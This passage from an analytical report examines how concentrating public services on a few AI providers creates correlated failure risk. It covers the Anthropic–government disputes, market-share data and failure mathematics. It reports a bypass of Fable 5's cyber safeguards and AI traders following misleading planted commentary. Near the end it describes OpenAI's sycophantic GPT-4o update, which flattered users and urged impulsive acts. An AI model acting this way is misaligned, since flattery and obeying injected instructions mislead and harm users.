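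The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break". Examining every use of Claude by each of the Pentagon's main contractors would have brought delay, expense and uncertainty. When a buyer cannot easily see where its suppliers use a model, a total ban can seem easier than a targeted one, and more services then lose the model.

Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labelled a threat. If she is right, changing provider has not removed the risk of another sudden withdrawal.

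According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

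### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic introduced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable 5 had more safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 went to selected organisations. At 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The company had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States.

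Anthropic believed the government had learned of a reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic thought that no provider could yet make a model's safeguards perfect, so a rule of withdrawing any model with such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases. According to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026), the government feared that hostile actors could use the models once they had bypassed the safeguards.

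The directive did not require a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic cut off everyone because it could not reliably separate foreign nationals from Americans in real time, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. A provider can estimate which country a request comes from, but a person's location does not reveal their citizenship. The problem is harder when a business or agency builds a service on the provider's API, because the provider may know the business or agency but not the service's users. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to start checking users' nationality.

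Because of a reported weakness in one model's safeguards, all customers of two models lost access to them at once. Better prompts or more careful checks of the model's answers would not have protected deployers, since nothing had gone wrong in their own services.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8 (Fortune, 2026). For a business that had begun to try Fable 5, the obvious fallback was the Claude model it had been using the week before, with the same account, the same API and prompts it had already tested. Some customers may have switched to rivals instead, but there are no public figures on how many did.

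In late June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had relaxed the controls, and access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. The company promised to give federal authorities its most advanced models to test before release. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

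The suspension was a weak test of dependence because hardly any public service could have moved its work to Fable 5, retested it and retired the old system in three days. Most customers therefore had little to undo. A similar order against a model that agencies had used for two years would be a stronger test, especially if it also covered the older versions.

The February order had already shown the limits of falling back on an older model from the same provider. It applied to Anthropic as a company, so an agency that kept a previous version of Claude in reserve would have lost that too, although the same backup would have worked well in June.

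A nationality rule is also a greater danger to governments outside the United States. The June directive did not cover Claude Sonnet 4, the model listed in GOV.UK Chat's public record. If a future directive covered the chatbot's model, checking nationality would not keep the service open, because most users are foreign nationals under American law.

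## Provider concentration and its causes

Privacy International noted that the Pentagon came to rely on Claude alone for classified work, even though it had offered $200 million contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The *Herfindahl-Hirschman index* (HHI) measures concentration as the sum of the squares of all providers' shares. By contract value, the four companies had equal shares, so the HHI was 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, but on classified networks it was 1 because Anthropic was the only provider.

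Slow security clearance explains at least part of the Pentagon's dependence. So the second premise, that switching costs keep use concentrated, is only one possible explanation.

### Models

Estimates differ on which provider's models businesses use most. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic at 32% of large companies' use in mid-2025, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20%, Meta at 9% and DeepSeek at 1%. Depending on how the other 13% is divided, these shares give an HHI between 0.21 and 0.23, about the same as four or five equal providers. *While Google and OpenAI battle for model dominance, Anthropic is quietly winning* reports that Menlo's figures for 2025 spending gave Anthropic 40% and OpenAI 27%, and that programming tools were the most popular business use. But *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey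 by another investor, a16z, gave OpenAI about 56% of spending.

Ramp, a company that manages business expenses, counts customers instead of money. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 43.8% of the US businesses on its platform paid Anthropic in August 2026 and 39.8% paid OpenAI. Many paid both, so these figures are not market shares and cannot be used to calculate an HHI. OpenAI leads among the platforms companies mainly use to build agents. Of 162 companies that named their main platform in August, 33% chose OpenAI's, 24% Google's and 11% Anthropic's (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*).

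There seem to be no published estimates of how many public services in Britain or the United States run on each provider's models. British records name the model behind some tools, such as GOV.UK Chat and Consult, but these records are not enough to calculate each provider's market share. Internet Policy Review reports that about half of NHS trusts in England have AI tools that help radiologists review chest X-rays, but this figure does not show how many companies supply them.

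The closest substitute is a survey of 130 financial regulators in the *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which found that 48% used OpenAI's models and 24% used no general-purpose model. OpenAI therefore served about 63% of the regulators that used any. Some of this use must be light, because 48% of the regulators were still only exploring AI or had not engaged with it. Even if all the others used a model, about a quarter of the 130 regulators must have been using one while still exploring. Losing access would matter little to a regulator whose staff are just trying out a chatbot.

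### Cloud hosts and integrators

Computer Weekly's *Breaking the stranglehold* drew on spending data for more than 1,100 central and local public bodies in Britain. In 2023/24, 95% of them paid for *hyperscale* cloud, meaning the very large platforms, chiefly those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The figure rises to 99% when software that runs on those platforms is included. Of 22 government departments, 13 spent at least half their technology budget on hyperscale cloud, directly or through resellers.

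The amount of money is less certain. *Britain's US cloud habit is now a billion-pound risk* (Stan, 2026) reports that public bodies spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers, including £9.9 billion with the hyperscale companies or their resellers. The government's estimate of its cloud spending, which *Improving public sector spending with the cloud cost data solution* (2025) repeats, is only "more than £1 billion" a year. By Computer Weekly's count, the Ministry of Defence alone spent £1.09 billion. Resellers also sell other things, which may explain some of the gap between the £9.9 billion and the government's estimate.

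These figures cover all cloud services, so the 95% would include a council that keeps its email with Microsoft and uses no AI. The figures are better evidence of where public bodies are likely to buy models than of which models those bodies use now.

Among British financial firms, cloud providers were more concentrated than model providers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that the top three companies made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, but 44% of the model providers. In the 2026 survey, the top three had 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

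Other companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms rated most important in 2026, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents said they knew these outside systems deeply, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, and ten of them accounted for 43% of all the systems.

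Integrators are the hardest to measure. Many organisations do their own integration. Of the regulators that Garvey and colleagues surveyed, 65% had built internal workflows on outside models, and the British government's AI incubator built Consult in house. Services like these have no outside integrator whose failure could disrupt several agencies at once, as a failure at Palantir might have disrupted the many military users of Maven.

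### What revenue leaves out

Even reliable revenue figures would be a poor guide to how many services depend on a provider. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 cost $50 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost $6, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). Suppose nine agencies each generate a million tokens a month, eight of them with Luna and one with Mythos 5. OpenAI earns $48 and Anthropic earns $50, just over half the total, but a fault in Mythos 5 affects only one of the nine agencies.

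Revenue also mainly reflects the heaviest users. On Ramp's platform, the 1% of firms that spent most paid $7,205 per employee in August, and Ramp says this group accounts for the vast majority of providers' business revenue. If much of that money pays for programming, a provider that programmers favour can lead the market even if few public services use its models. Revenue figures can also miss public-sector use, since a ministry that uses OpenAI's models through IBM is counted in IBM's sales, and an agency on a free trial isn't counted at all, though it may already be using the model on real cases.

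### Competing explanations for concentration

High training costs limit how many companies can offer a leading model, but they do not explain why an agency stays with its provider.

Quality might explain provider concentration. A 2024 Menlo Ventures survey, quoted in Willison (2024), found that some businesses had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet once it became the best model available. When asked what prompts a move, organisations most often named security and safety (46%), price (44%) and performance (42%). PitchBook argues that the price per token is almost no guide to the cost of a finished task, because a model that fails and retries uses more tokens. If so, buyers who settle on the same expensive model may simply be making a good choice.

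Existing cloud contracts can also influence the choice of model. Nicky Stewart, an adviser to the Open Cloud Coalition, told Computer Weekly that British departments gave cloud companies contracts without competition, some worth hundreds of millions of pounds, and then promised to spend set amounts with them. Her organisation campaigns on competition in cloud services, so she is not neutral. But the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, heard similar complaints from others (*Appendix K* of its cloud investigation). In July 2025 the CMA found the market "highly concentrated", with harm to competition. Spending commitments favour the models that the cloud company sells, so they would still lock customers in even if models were easier to swap.

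A provider that also builds the service could tie a department to itself even more closely. Xu and colleagues modelled an extreme case, in which the provider and the deployer merge. The merged firm invests more in adapting its model because it no longer pays a licence fee, but it also commits to that model even when a rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

Security approval limits first-time buyers as well as existing customers. Even an agency with no AI would have had only one provider to choose from on the Pentagon's classified networks. Introductory offers, by contrast, have a lasting effect only if switching costs are high. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1. Such an offer can win many customers at once, but they have little reason to stay when the price rises unless leaving is expensive.

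The same purchasing records that would reveal lock-in, by comparing first-time buyers with renewing agencies, could help to separate the other causes too.

| Cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Training cost | Every buyer chooses among the same few providers, but individual agencies move freely between them |
| Quality | First-time and renewing buyers both turn to a new leader soon after its release |
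| Cloud contracts | Agencies on the same cloud choose the same models, even when buying for the first time |
| Security approval | Shares shift when a rival gains approval |
| Introductory offers | Use drops when the discount ends |
| Lock-in to a model | Renewing agencies keep models that first-time buyers with similar work avoid |

Several causes of concentration may operate together, so the best evidence would come from a sudden fall in switching costs while prices and quality stayed the same. Telephone regulators in Hong Kong and elsewhere came close to running that experiment when they let customers keep their numbers when switching providers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of AI in public services.

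### Changes of leader since 2024

The business market has changed leaders faster than strong lock-in would allow. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share fell from 50% in 2023 to 34% in 2024 and 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 24% and then 40%. On Ramp's platform, one business in 25 paid Anthropic in January 2025, and nearly one in five did a year later. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026, by 34.4% to 32.3%. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, described the cost of switching between models as minimal in the company's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

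As with the OpenRouter figures, fast growth makes this evidence weaker than it looks. Business spending on AI reached $177 billion in 2026, more than four times the previous year's total, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). A provider with half the market in 2025 could have kept every customer at the same level of spending and still had less than an eighth of the market in 2026.

In Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian looked for businesses switching from OpenAI to Anthropic. About 4% of each company's business customers cancelled every month. At a steady rate, that is about 39% in a year, which suggests that customers can leave. But OpenAI's cancellation rate would have been higher if businesses had been leaving it for Anthropic. About 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, so most of Anthropic's growth came from companies adding a second provider. By January 2026,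 16% of businesses on Ramp's platform paid both, twice the share a year earlier.

Paying for a model also doesn't mean building a service on it. According to Marshall, 69% of companies that had OpenAI's agent tools used them as their main platform, compared with only 38% of those that had Anthropic's. A company can quickly subscribe to Claude for its programmers and still keep its customer-service agent on OpenAI's platform for years.

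For businesses, lock-in seems to explain little of the concentration among model providers. A few companies still have most of the market, but customers have readily brought in new providers, and training costs and differences in quality could produce the same concentration. Lock-in is a more plausible explanation for public bodies, which have higher retesting and approval costs and often long cloud contracts.

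### How free switching could crowd agencies together

A more serious objection to the premise is that switching costs may limit concentration by keeping agencies locked in to different providers. If they could all switch freely, they might all choose the same one.

Suppose ten agencies do similar work. Four use provider A, three use B and three use C. A's newest model would be worth £50,000 a year more to each agency than B's or C's, but switching providers costs £400,000. Over a three-year contract the gain is £150,000, so nobody switches. If switching becomes free, the six agencies on B and C move to A. The next year B releases a better model, and all ten switch to B.

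| Situation | A | B | C | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving costs £400,000 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.34 |
| Moving is free and A leads | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moving is free and B leads | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

A bad update from A could reach four agencies before switching became free and ten afterwards. Yet the six agencies that moved to A made a sensible choice, and each is £50,000 a year better off. Competition may also look healthy if A, B and C each lead for a year, because every provider then averages a third of the market over the three years. A regulator that calculated the HHI from those averages would get 0.33, although all ten agencies were using the same model on any given day.

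Switching costs preserve variety only where it already exists. If all ten agencies had bought their first model in the same year, through the same government purchasing scheme, they might all have chosen A. High switching costs would then have kept them with A after B and C caught up. Switching costs are more likely to preserve variety when agencies adopted AI at different times and under different leaders.

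### When quick exit and second providers make up for it

Defenders of easier switching can reply that it also lets agencies leave a failing provider quickly. If moving takes 100 days, a fault at A causes 400 agency-days of bad service for the four locked-in agencies. If moving takes 10 days, it causes only 100 agency-days across all ten agencies. Free switching leads to less bad service in this example as long as agencies can leave in fewer than 40 days.

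That comparison treats ten agencies failing for one day as no worse than one agency failing for ten days. Simultaneous failures could be much worse if the agencies normally cover for each other. B and C would also need enough computing capacity to take ten new customers at once. And agencies leave quickly only if they notice the fault. If A's model flatters officials for six months before anyone complains, easy exit doesn't help during that time, and ten agencies will have taken its advice instead of four.

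Easier switching should also make multihoming more practical, because an agency that can retest quickly can keep a second provider ready. Businesses already use several providers. a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both. But they may not be using one to back up the other. Ramp describes engineers preferring one model and the sales team another, with the company paying for both. If the engineers' model goes down, the sales team's model helps only if someone has already tested it on the engineers' work.

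British government systems have the same problem with cloud hosts. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* examined internet records for 19 departments and 10 councils and found that Microsoft, Google and Amazon mostly did different jobs, such as routing traffic or checking users' identities. None could easily take over from another. Suppose three hosts are each down 1% of the time, independently. A service that needs all three will be down about 3% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single host, while one that can run on any of them will be down about 0.0001% of the time.

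Whether agencies choose the same provider depends mainly on how far they agree about which model is best. They are likely to agree when they do similar work, read the same test results and choose from the same list of approved suppliers, which describes public bodies better than businesses. Customers should be more likely to keep using different providers when the leading models are close in quality or are better at different tasks. Businesses have not all moved to one provider so far. Four months after Anthropic took the lead on Ramp's platform, OpenAI was only four percentage points behind. Concentration may also slow if the leading provider runs short of computing capacity. Ramp noted frequent outages at Claude around the time Anthropic moved ahead.

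Whether agencies keep a second provider depends on what it costs to maintain. Suppose an agency expects to lose access for 10 days once every five years, at a cost of £20,000 a day. A tested second provider that prevented the loss would be worth £40,000 a year. If keeping it tested costs £60,000 a year, the agency won't keep one, but if reusable tests halve that cost, it will. Making it cheaper to switch providers doesn't change this decision unless testing also becomes cheaper. A rule that made models' APIs compatible but left every agency to retest from scratch could therefore make it easier to move to the leading provider without making a second provider worth its cost.

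## Correlated failure: the arithmetic of sharing a provider

When many agencies use the same provider, the average number of failures may stay the same, but more of them happen at the same time. Suppose a country runs 100 public services on AI models, and each service has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 a day, whether or not the services share a provider. The table assumes that when a provider fails, every service that uses it fails too.

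| How the services fail | Nothing fails | Ten or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 37% | About 1 in 13 million | Practically never |
| On five independent providers, 20 services each | 95.1% | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| On one provider | 99% | 1% | 1% |

If 100 services share one provider, 99 days in 100 pass without any failure, compared with 37 in 100 if each service fails independently. On the remaining day, all 100 fail. Splitting the services equally among five providers makes a loss of 20 more likely, but all 100 almost never fail together. The choice between one provider and five therefore depends on how much worse it is to lose 100 services at once than to lose 20 on each of five days.

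### The variance formula

The *variance* of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean, so it rises when extreme days become more common or more extreme. Let provider *i* serve a share sᵢ of all services, and let Xᵢ be 1 on a day when that provider fails and 0 otherwise. Each provider fails with probability *q*. The share of services that are down is

D = s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + …

Because the shares add up to 1, the mean of D is *q*, however many providers there are. Each Xᵢ has variance q(1 − q). If the failures of any two providers have correlation *r*, where 0 means independence and 1 means they always fail together, their covariance is r × q(1 − q).

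The variance of D contains a term sᵢ²q(1 − q) for each provider and a term sᵢsⱼ × r × q(1 − q) for each ordered pair of different providers. The squared shares add up to the HHI. All the products of shares, squares included, add up to (s₁ + s₂ + …)² = 1, so the products for different providers must add up to 1 − HHI. This gives

Var(D) = q(1 − q)[HHI + r(1 − HHI)].

The factor *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unreliable a single provider is. Inside the brackets, HHI is the contribution from providers failing on their own, and *r*(1 − HHI) is the contribution from different providers failing together. With one provider, the HHI is 1 and *r* has no effect. If *r* is 0, the variance is proportional to the HHI, so five equal providers have a fifth of the variance of one. If *r* is 1, adding providers does not reduce the variance.

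The expression in brackets equals r + (1 − r)HHI, so spreading services across more providers can never bring it below *r*. At r = 0.6, it is 1 for one provider, 0.68 for five equal providers and 0.62 for twenty. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, derived the version for equal shares to describe AI trading programs, and used the term "floor" for the part that remains.

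When failures are rare, *r* is roughly the chance that another provider has failed, given that one has. The exact chance is q + r(1 − q), which is about 61% when q = 2% and r = 0.6.

Measuring *r* is harder, and some disagreements about its value come from different views of what counts as coincidence. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that estimates of excess agreement between models can almost vanish when the analyst chooses a different baseline, such as one that allows for some questions being hard for every model. The formula makes no such allowance, because two agencies that misread the same difficult letter have both failed, whatever the cause. But an agency thinking of changing provider needs to know the cause, since a rival model may be just as likely to misread the letter.

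The shares must also be measured at the level where the fault occurs. Ten vendors with equal shares have an HHI of 0.1, but if all ten resell one model, the HHI for a fault in that model is 1. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) makes this point about insurers that buy from several vendors, and gives the example of a language model that mistakes a threat of legal action for a filed lawsuit.

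### One good provider or five worse ones

Spreading services across providers may mean using some that fail more often. One way to weigh reliability against variety is to measure harm as the square of D, the share of services that are down. Losing 20 of 100 services then scores 0.2² = 0.04 and losing all 100 scores 1, so five times the failures cause 25 times the harm. Expected harm is the variance of D plus the square of its mean, q, or Var(D) + q².

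| Providers | Chance that each fails | *r* | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | n/a | 0.0100 |
| Five equal | 2% | 0 | 0.0043 |
| Five equal | 2% | 0.36 | 0.0100 |
| Five equal | 2% | 0.6 | 0.0137 |

The last row, for instance, is 0.02 × 0.98 × (0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) + 0.02². Using five providers that are each twice as unreliable as the best one is still better than using the best one alone, unless *r* is above about 0.36. If their failures were independent, each of the five could fail 4.3% of the time before together they did as much expected harm as the best provider alone.

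The case for spreading across providers is therefore strong only if rival providers fail fairly independently *and* joint failures do extra harm. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, the five providers cause twice as much harm as the one, whatever the value of *r*. If all six providers are equally reliable, the five do less harm on the squared measure at any *r* below 1.

### Where the assumptions give way

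The assumption that a provider's failure hits all its services is close to true for an outage. It may not hold for a faulty update, because agencies use different versions, instructions and checks. Suppose each agency on a single provider has its own check, which independently stops half of that provider's failures from reaching the public. The expected harm then falls from 0.0100 to about 0.0025, nearly as low as the 0.0021 for five independent providers of the same quality without checks. If the checks all miss the same faults, perhaps because one model runs them all, the harm falls only to 0.0050. Local checks can therefore give much of the protection of a second provider, as long as they don't all miss the same faults.

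The formula also gives every provider the same *q*, regardless of size. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* that a model's popularity can attract attackers, because the prize grows with the number of systems that use the model but the cost of the attack does not. Popularity could also make a model safer, since a large provider has more money for testing and more customers to report faults.

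Finally, *r* describes pairs of providers, so it is enough to calculate the squared harm but not the chance that all five fail on the same day. A planner who worries mainly about that event needs to know more about what could cause it, such as a cloud host that serves all five.

### When joint failures do extra harm

Shared backup is the clearest reason harm can grow faster than the number of failures. Suppose ten benefits offices share a pool of temporary caseworkers large enough to run two offices by hand. The pool covers all ten failures if each office loses its model on a different day, but if all ten lose it on the same day, eight offices stop work.

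Banks present a similar problem. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, start from the observation that economic disruption tends to grow disproportionately as more banks fail at once. A bank makes itself safer by spreading its money across many investments. But if every bank does so in the same way, they all hold much the same investments, which can raise the chance that many fail together.

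Loss of trust might behave like this too. People may attribute one bad chatbot to a careless office, but start to avoid online services altogether if the chatbots in every office fail. Or they might blame the provider and forgive the offices.

Other harms simply add up. If a model wrongly refuses 100 unconnected people, each suffers about as much whether the refusals come in one week or over several years. The squared measure would then exaggerate the danger of joint failure, unless the agency's appeals staff could not handle 100 cases at once.

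Harm can even grow more slowly than the number of failures. A fault in 100 services may be easier to notice than one in a single office, and one correction from the provider can repair them all. Hedden and Raghavan similarly note that hiring discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm makes every decision. The security researcher Dan Geer, a co-author of *CyberInsecurity*, saw the same attraction in 2005, when his *monoculture on the back of the envelope* described a choice between embracing monoculture to manage risk consistently and avoiding it to survive.

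Variety is a disadvantage when a single failure is enough to cause the whole loss. Geer calculated that if one infected computer can infect a whole office of 5,000, the office has an even chance of infection once each machine's risk reaches about 1 in 7,200. Suppose 100 services can read one confidential database, and any model that an attacker fools will leak it. If the services share one provider with a 1% chance of failing, the database has a 1% chance of leaking, and spreading them across five independent providers with the same chance of failing raises that to 4.9%.

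A simulated stock market shows a benefit and a risk of sharing a model. Ross and colleagues filled each market with AI traders of a single kind and traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of AI traders rose, prices followed the stock's true value more closely. But when every AI trader received the same commentary, which claimed that the stated value was 25–30% too high, prices became less accurate as that share rose. In markets with only AI traders, the average error reached five to seven times the baseline. The commentary also told the traders to act on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed instructions.

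### When a better shared algorithm makes both users worse off

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, sharing an algorithm can do harm even when it works as designed. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

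Suppose two hospitals are each hiring one doctor from three applicants, of whom one is outstanding and the other two are equally ordinary. Each hospital's own panel ranks the outstanding doctor first 57% of the time, and the software does so 61% of the time. The Mallows model, one of the formulas for imperfect rankings that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, gives each hospital these chances of hiring her:

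| Choice | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own panels | 44.2% | 44.2% |
| Only A uses the software | 46.5% | 43.0% |
| Both use the software | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Each hospital improves its own chances by choosing the software, whatever the other does. But when both choose it, both do worse than if they had kept their panels. The software puts the outstanding doctor last 12.3% of the time, and then neither hospital hires her. Two separate panels both miss her only 11.6% of the time, even though each panel is less accurate than the software, because the second panel can correct the first one's mistake.

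Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under the Mallows model such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy, but the range of software accuracy that produces it can be narrow. In the hospital example, the trap appears only if the software ranks the outstanding doctor first between about 59% and 62% of the time. Below that range the hospitals would not both choose the software, and above it sharing leaves both better off.

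The losses in their examples are also small: about 4% in one case with two firms, while in a case with three firms average candidate quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. They left open how large the loss could become. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach. This bound holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, but only if each source is more likely than not to rank any two candidates in the right order.

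Hedden and Raghavan doubt that separate evaluators are as independent as the original model assumes. Interviewers share prejudices, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data, so two panels may overlook the same doctor. Hedden and Raghavan also simulated a third option, in which all firms use one ranking that averages their separate judgments. It chose better candidates than either separate rankings or an ordinary shared algorithm. So a shared system can keep the benefit of variety, but only if someone still pays for the separate judgments it combines.

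This model applies only to public services that choose from a common pool. Two research funders choosing from the same proposals, or two inspectorates deciding which factories to visit, could fall into the trap. A tax office and a hospital that use the same AI model to draft letters and summarise notes are not making such choices, so the danger for them is that a fault in the AI model affects both.

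### People whom every system fails

Averages can also hide how errors are distributed among people. Suppose 1,000 people are entitled to three benefits from three agencies, and each agency wrongly refuses 10% of them, for a total of 300 wrong refusals. If the agencies' errors are independent, about 243 people receive one refusal, 27 receive two, and one receives all three. If the agencies use the same model and it makes the same decision about a person each time, 100 people receive all three refusals and the other 900 receive none.

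*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines a *systemic failure* as a case in which every system a person encounters fails them. Its measure divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if errors were independent, so a ratio of 1 means failures overlap no more than they would by chance. In the example, the rate is 10% with the shared model and would be 0.1% with independent errors, which gives a ratio of 100.

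Whether this concentration is worse than 300 scattered refusals depends on the service. A family that might manage on two benefits may be unable to pay the rent if it loses all three. But someone with three refusals may also have more reason to appeal, and a successful appeal against one agency could expose the error at the others.

Bommasani and colleagues tested whether sharing components causes models to fail the same people. They trained some sets of models on the same examples and other sets on separate examples from the same source, using German credit records and US census data. The models trained on the same examples generally failed the same people more often. Overall error rates were nearly identical, so an agency that checked only its own model's accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

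Sharing a model gave less consistent results. The researchers adapted one image model to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, and compared the adapted models with models trained only on those photographs. Contrary to their expectation, the models with no shared starting point overlapped most in their failures. They suspect that the shared model's broader training kept it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. With language models, the overlap depended on how the researchers adapted the shared model to each task. Agencies that fine-tune the same model would therefore need to measure how much their failures overlap.

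Missing data can produce the same effect. Suppose one person in 1,000 in the population belongs to a group with unusual paperwork, and a training set contains 1,000 people drawn at random. The set has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group. If it contains nobody, every model trained on it may reject the group's members, since nothing in the data sets them apart. A set of 5,000 people would cut the chance to 0.7%. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that in such cases training more models on the same data cannot replace collecting more data.

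Better models do not necessarily help the people whom every system fails. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study, led by Rishi Bommasani, of nine commercial models for text, images and speech. When one model became more accurate, the improvement mainly helped people whom rival models already classified correctly.

### Costs that fall on other agencies

An agency that joins a popular provider pays for only part of the risk it adds. Suppose nine agencies of equal size use provider A, and a tenth is choosing between A and B. Each provider has a 1% chance of failing during the contract, independently of the other. Under the squared measure, a failure costs £1 million if it hits one agency, £81 million if it hits nine, and £100 million if it hits all ten. The affected agencies share the cost equally.

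If the tenth agency joins A, it adds £19 million to the cost of a failure there. It bears £10 million of this, and the other nine agencies each lose £10 million instead of £9 million. With a 1% chance of failure, the expected added cost is £190,000, of which the tenth agency bears £100,000. Its expected loss from joining B would be £10,000, ignoring the 1-in-10,000 chance that both providers fail. B is therefore £180,000 cheaper for the ten agencies together but only £90,000 cheaper for the tenth. If A's model is worth £120,000 more to the tenth agency than B's, it will choose A, and the group will be £60,000 worse off.

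In practice an agency may give even less weight to the shared risk. An agency that looks only at its own reliability sees a 1% chance of failure whichever provider it uses. Shelby argues that individual firms cannot see a shared dependency from their own position or remove it with their own controls. Some of the harm may also fall on people outside the agencies, such as claimants waiting for a payment.

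In a model of cyberattacks that spread between systems, Nagaraj and Lee similarly find that organisations spend too little on prevention when they decide separately. The shortfall grows with how far a failure can spread. The model supports intervention but doesn't establish how much is needed, because its numbers are illustrative.

Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. A government that bought AI models for all ten agencies would have reason to count the full £180,000. To do so, it would need a record of which model each service runs on and an estimate of how often A and B fail together.

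## How one provider's alignment failure reaches many services

On 25 February 2026, Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) listed three services affected by the same set of errors: the consumer app, the API and Claude for Government. Anthropic resolved the errors 22 minutes after its first notice. An alignment failure may reach fewer customers than these errors did, depending on whether it starts in a model's weights, in the instructions given to the model or in a filter.

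### Updates to the weights

Services that request the same version of a model get answers from identical copies of its weights. If the provider replaces the weights behind an existing model name, every customer using that name gets the new model's dispositions.

OpenAI's sycophantic (excessively flattering) update to GPT-4o spread this way. During training, the model writes answers, a set of *reward signals* scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

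OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

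OpenAI's account covers only ChatGPT, but the update probably also reached some businesses through the API. Developers could request a model called "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A service that used this name would have received the flattering model automatically, while one that named a fixed version would have stayed on that version. There seem to be no public figures on how many services used "chatgpt-4o-latest". Those that did may have kept the flattering behavior longer than ChatGPT did, because Sunday's fix was in ChatGPT's own instructions.

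OpenAI removed that name from the API in February 2026, after 91 days' notice, according to its *Deprecations* page. It still offers one called "chat-latest", which it pointed to a newer ChatGPT model on 7 October, though it recommends other models for live services.

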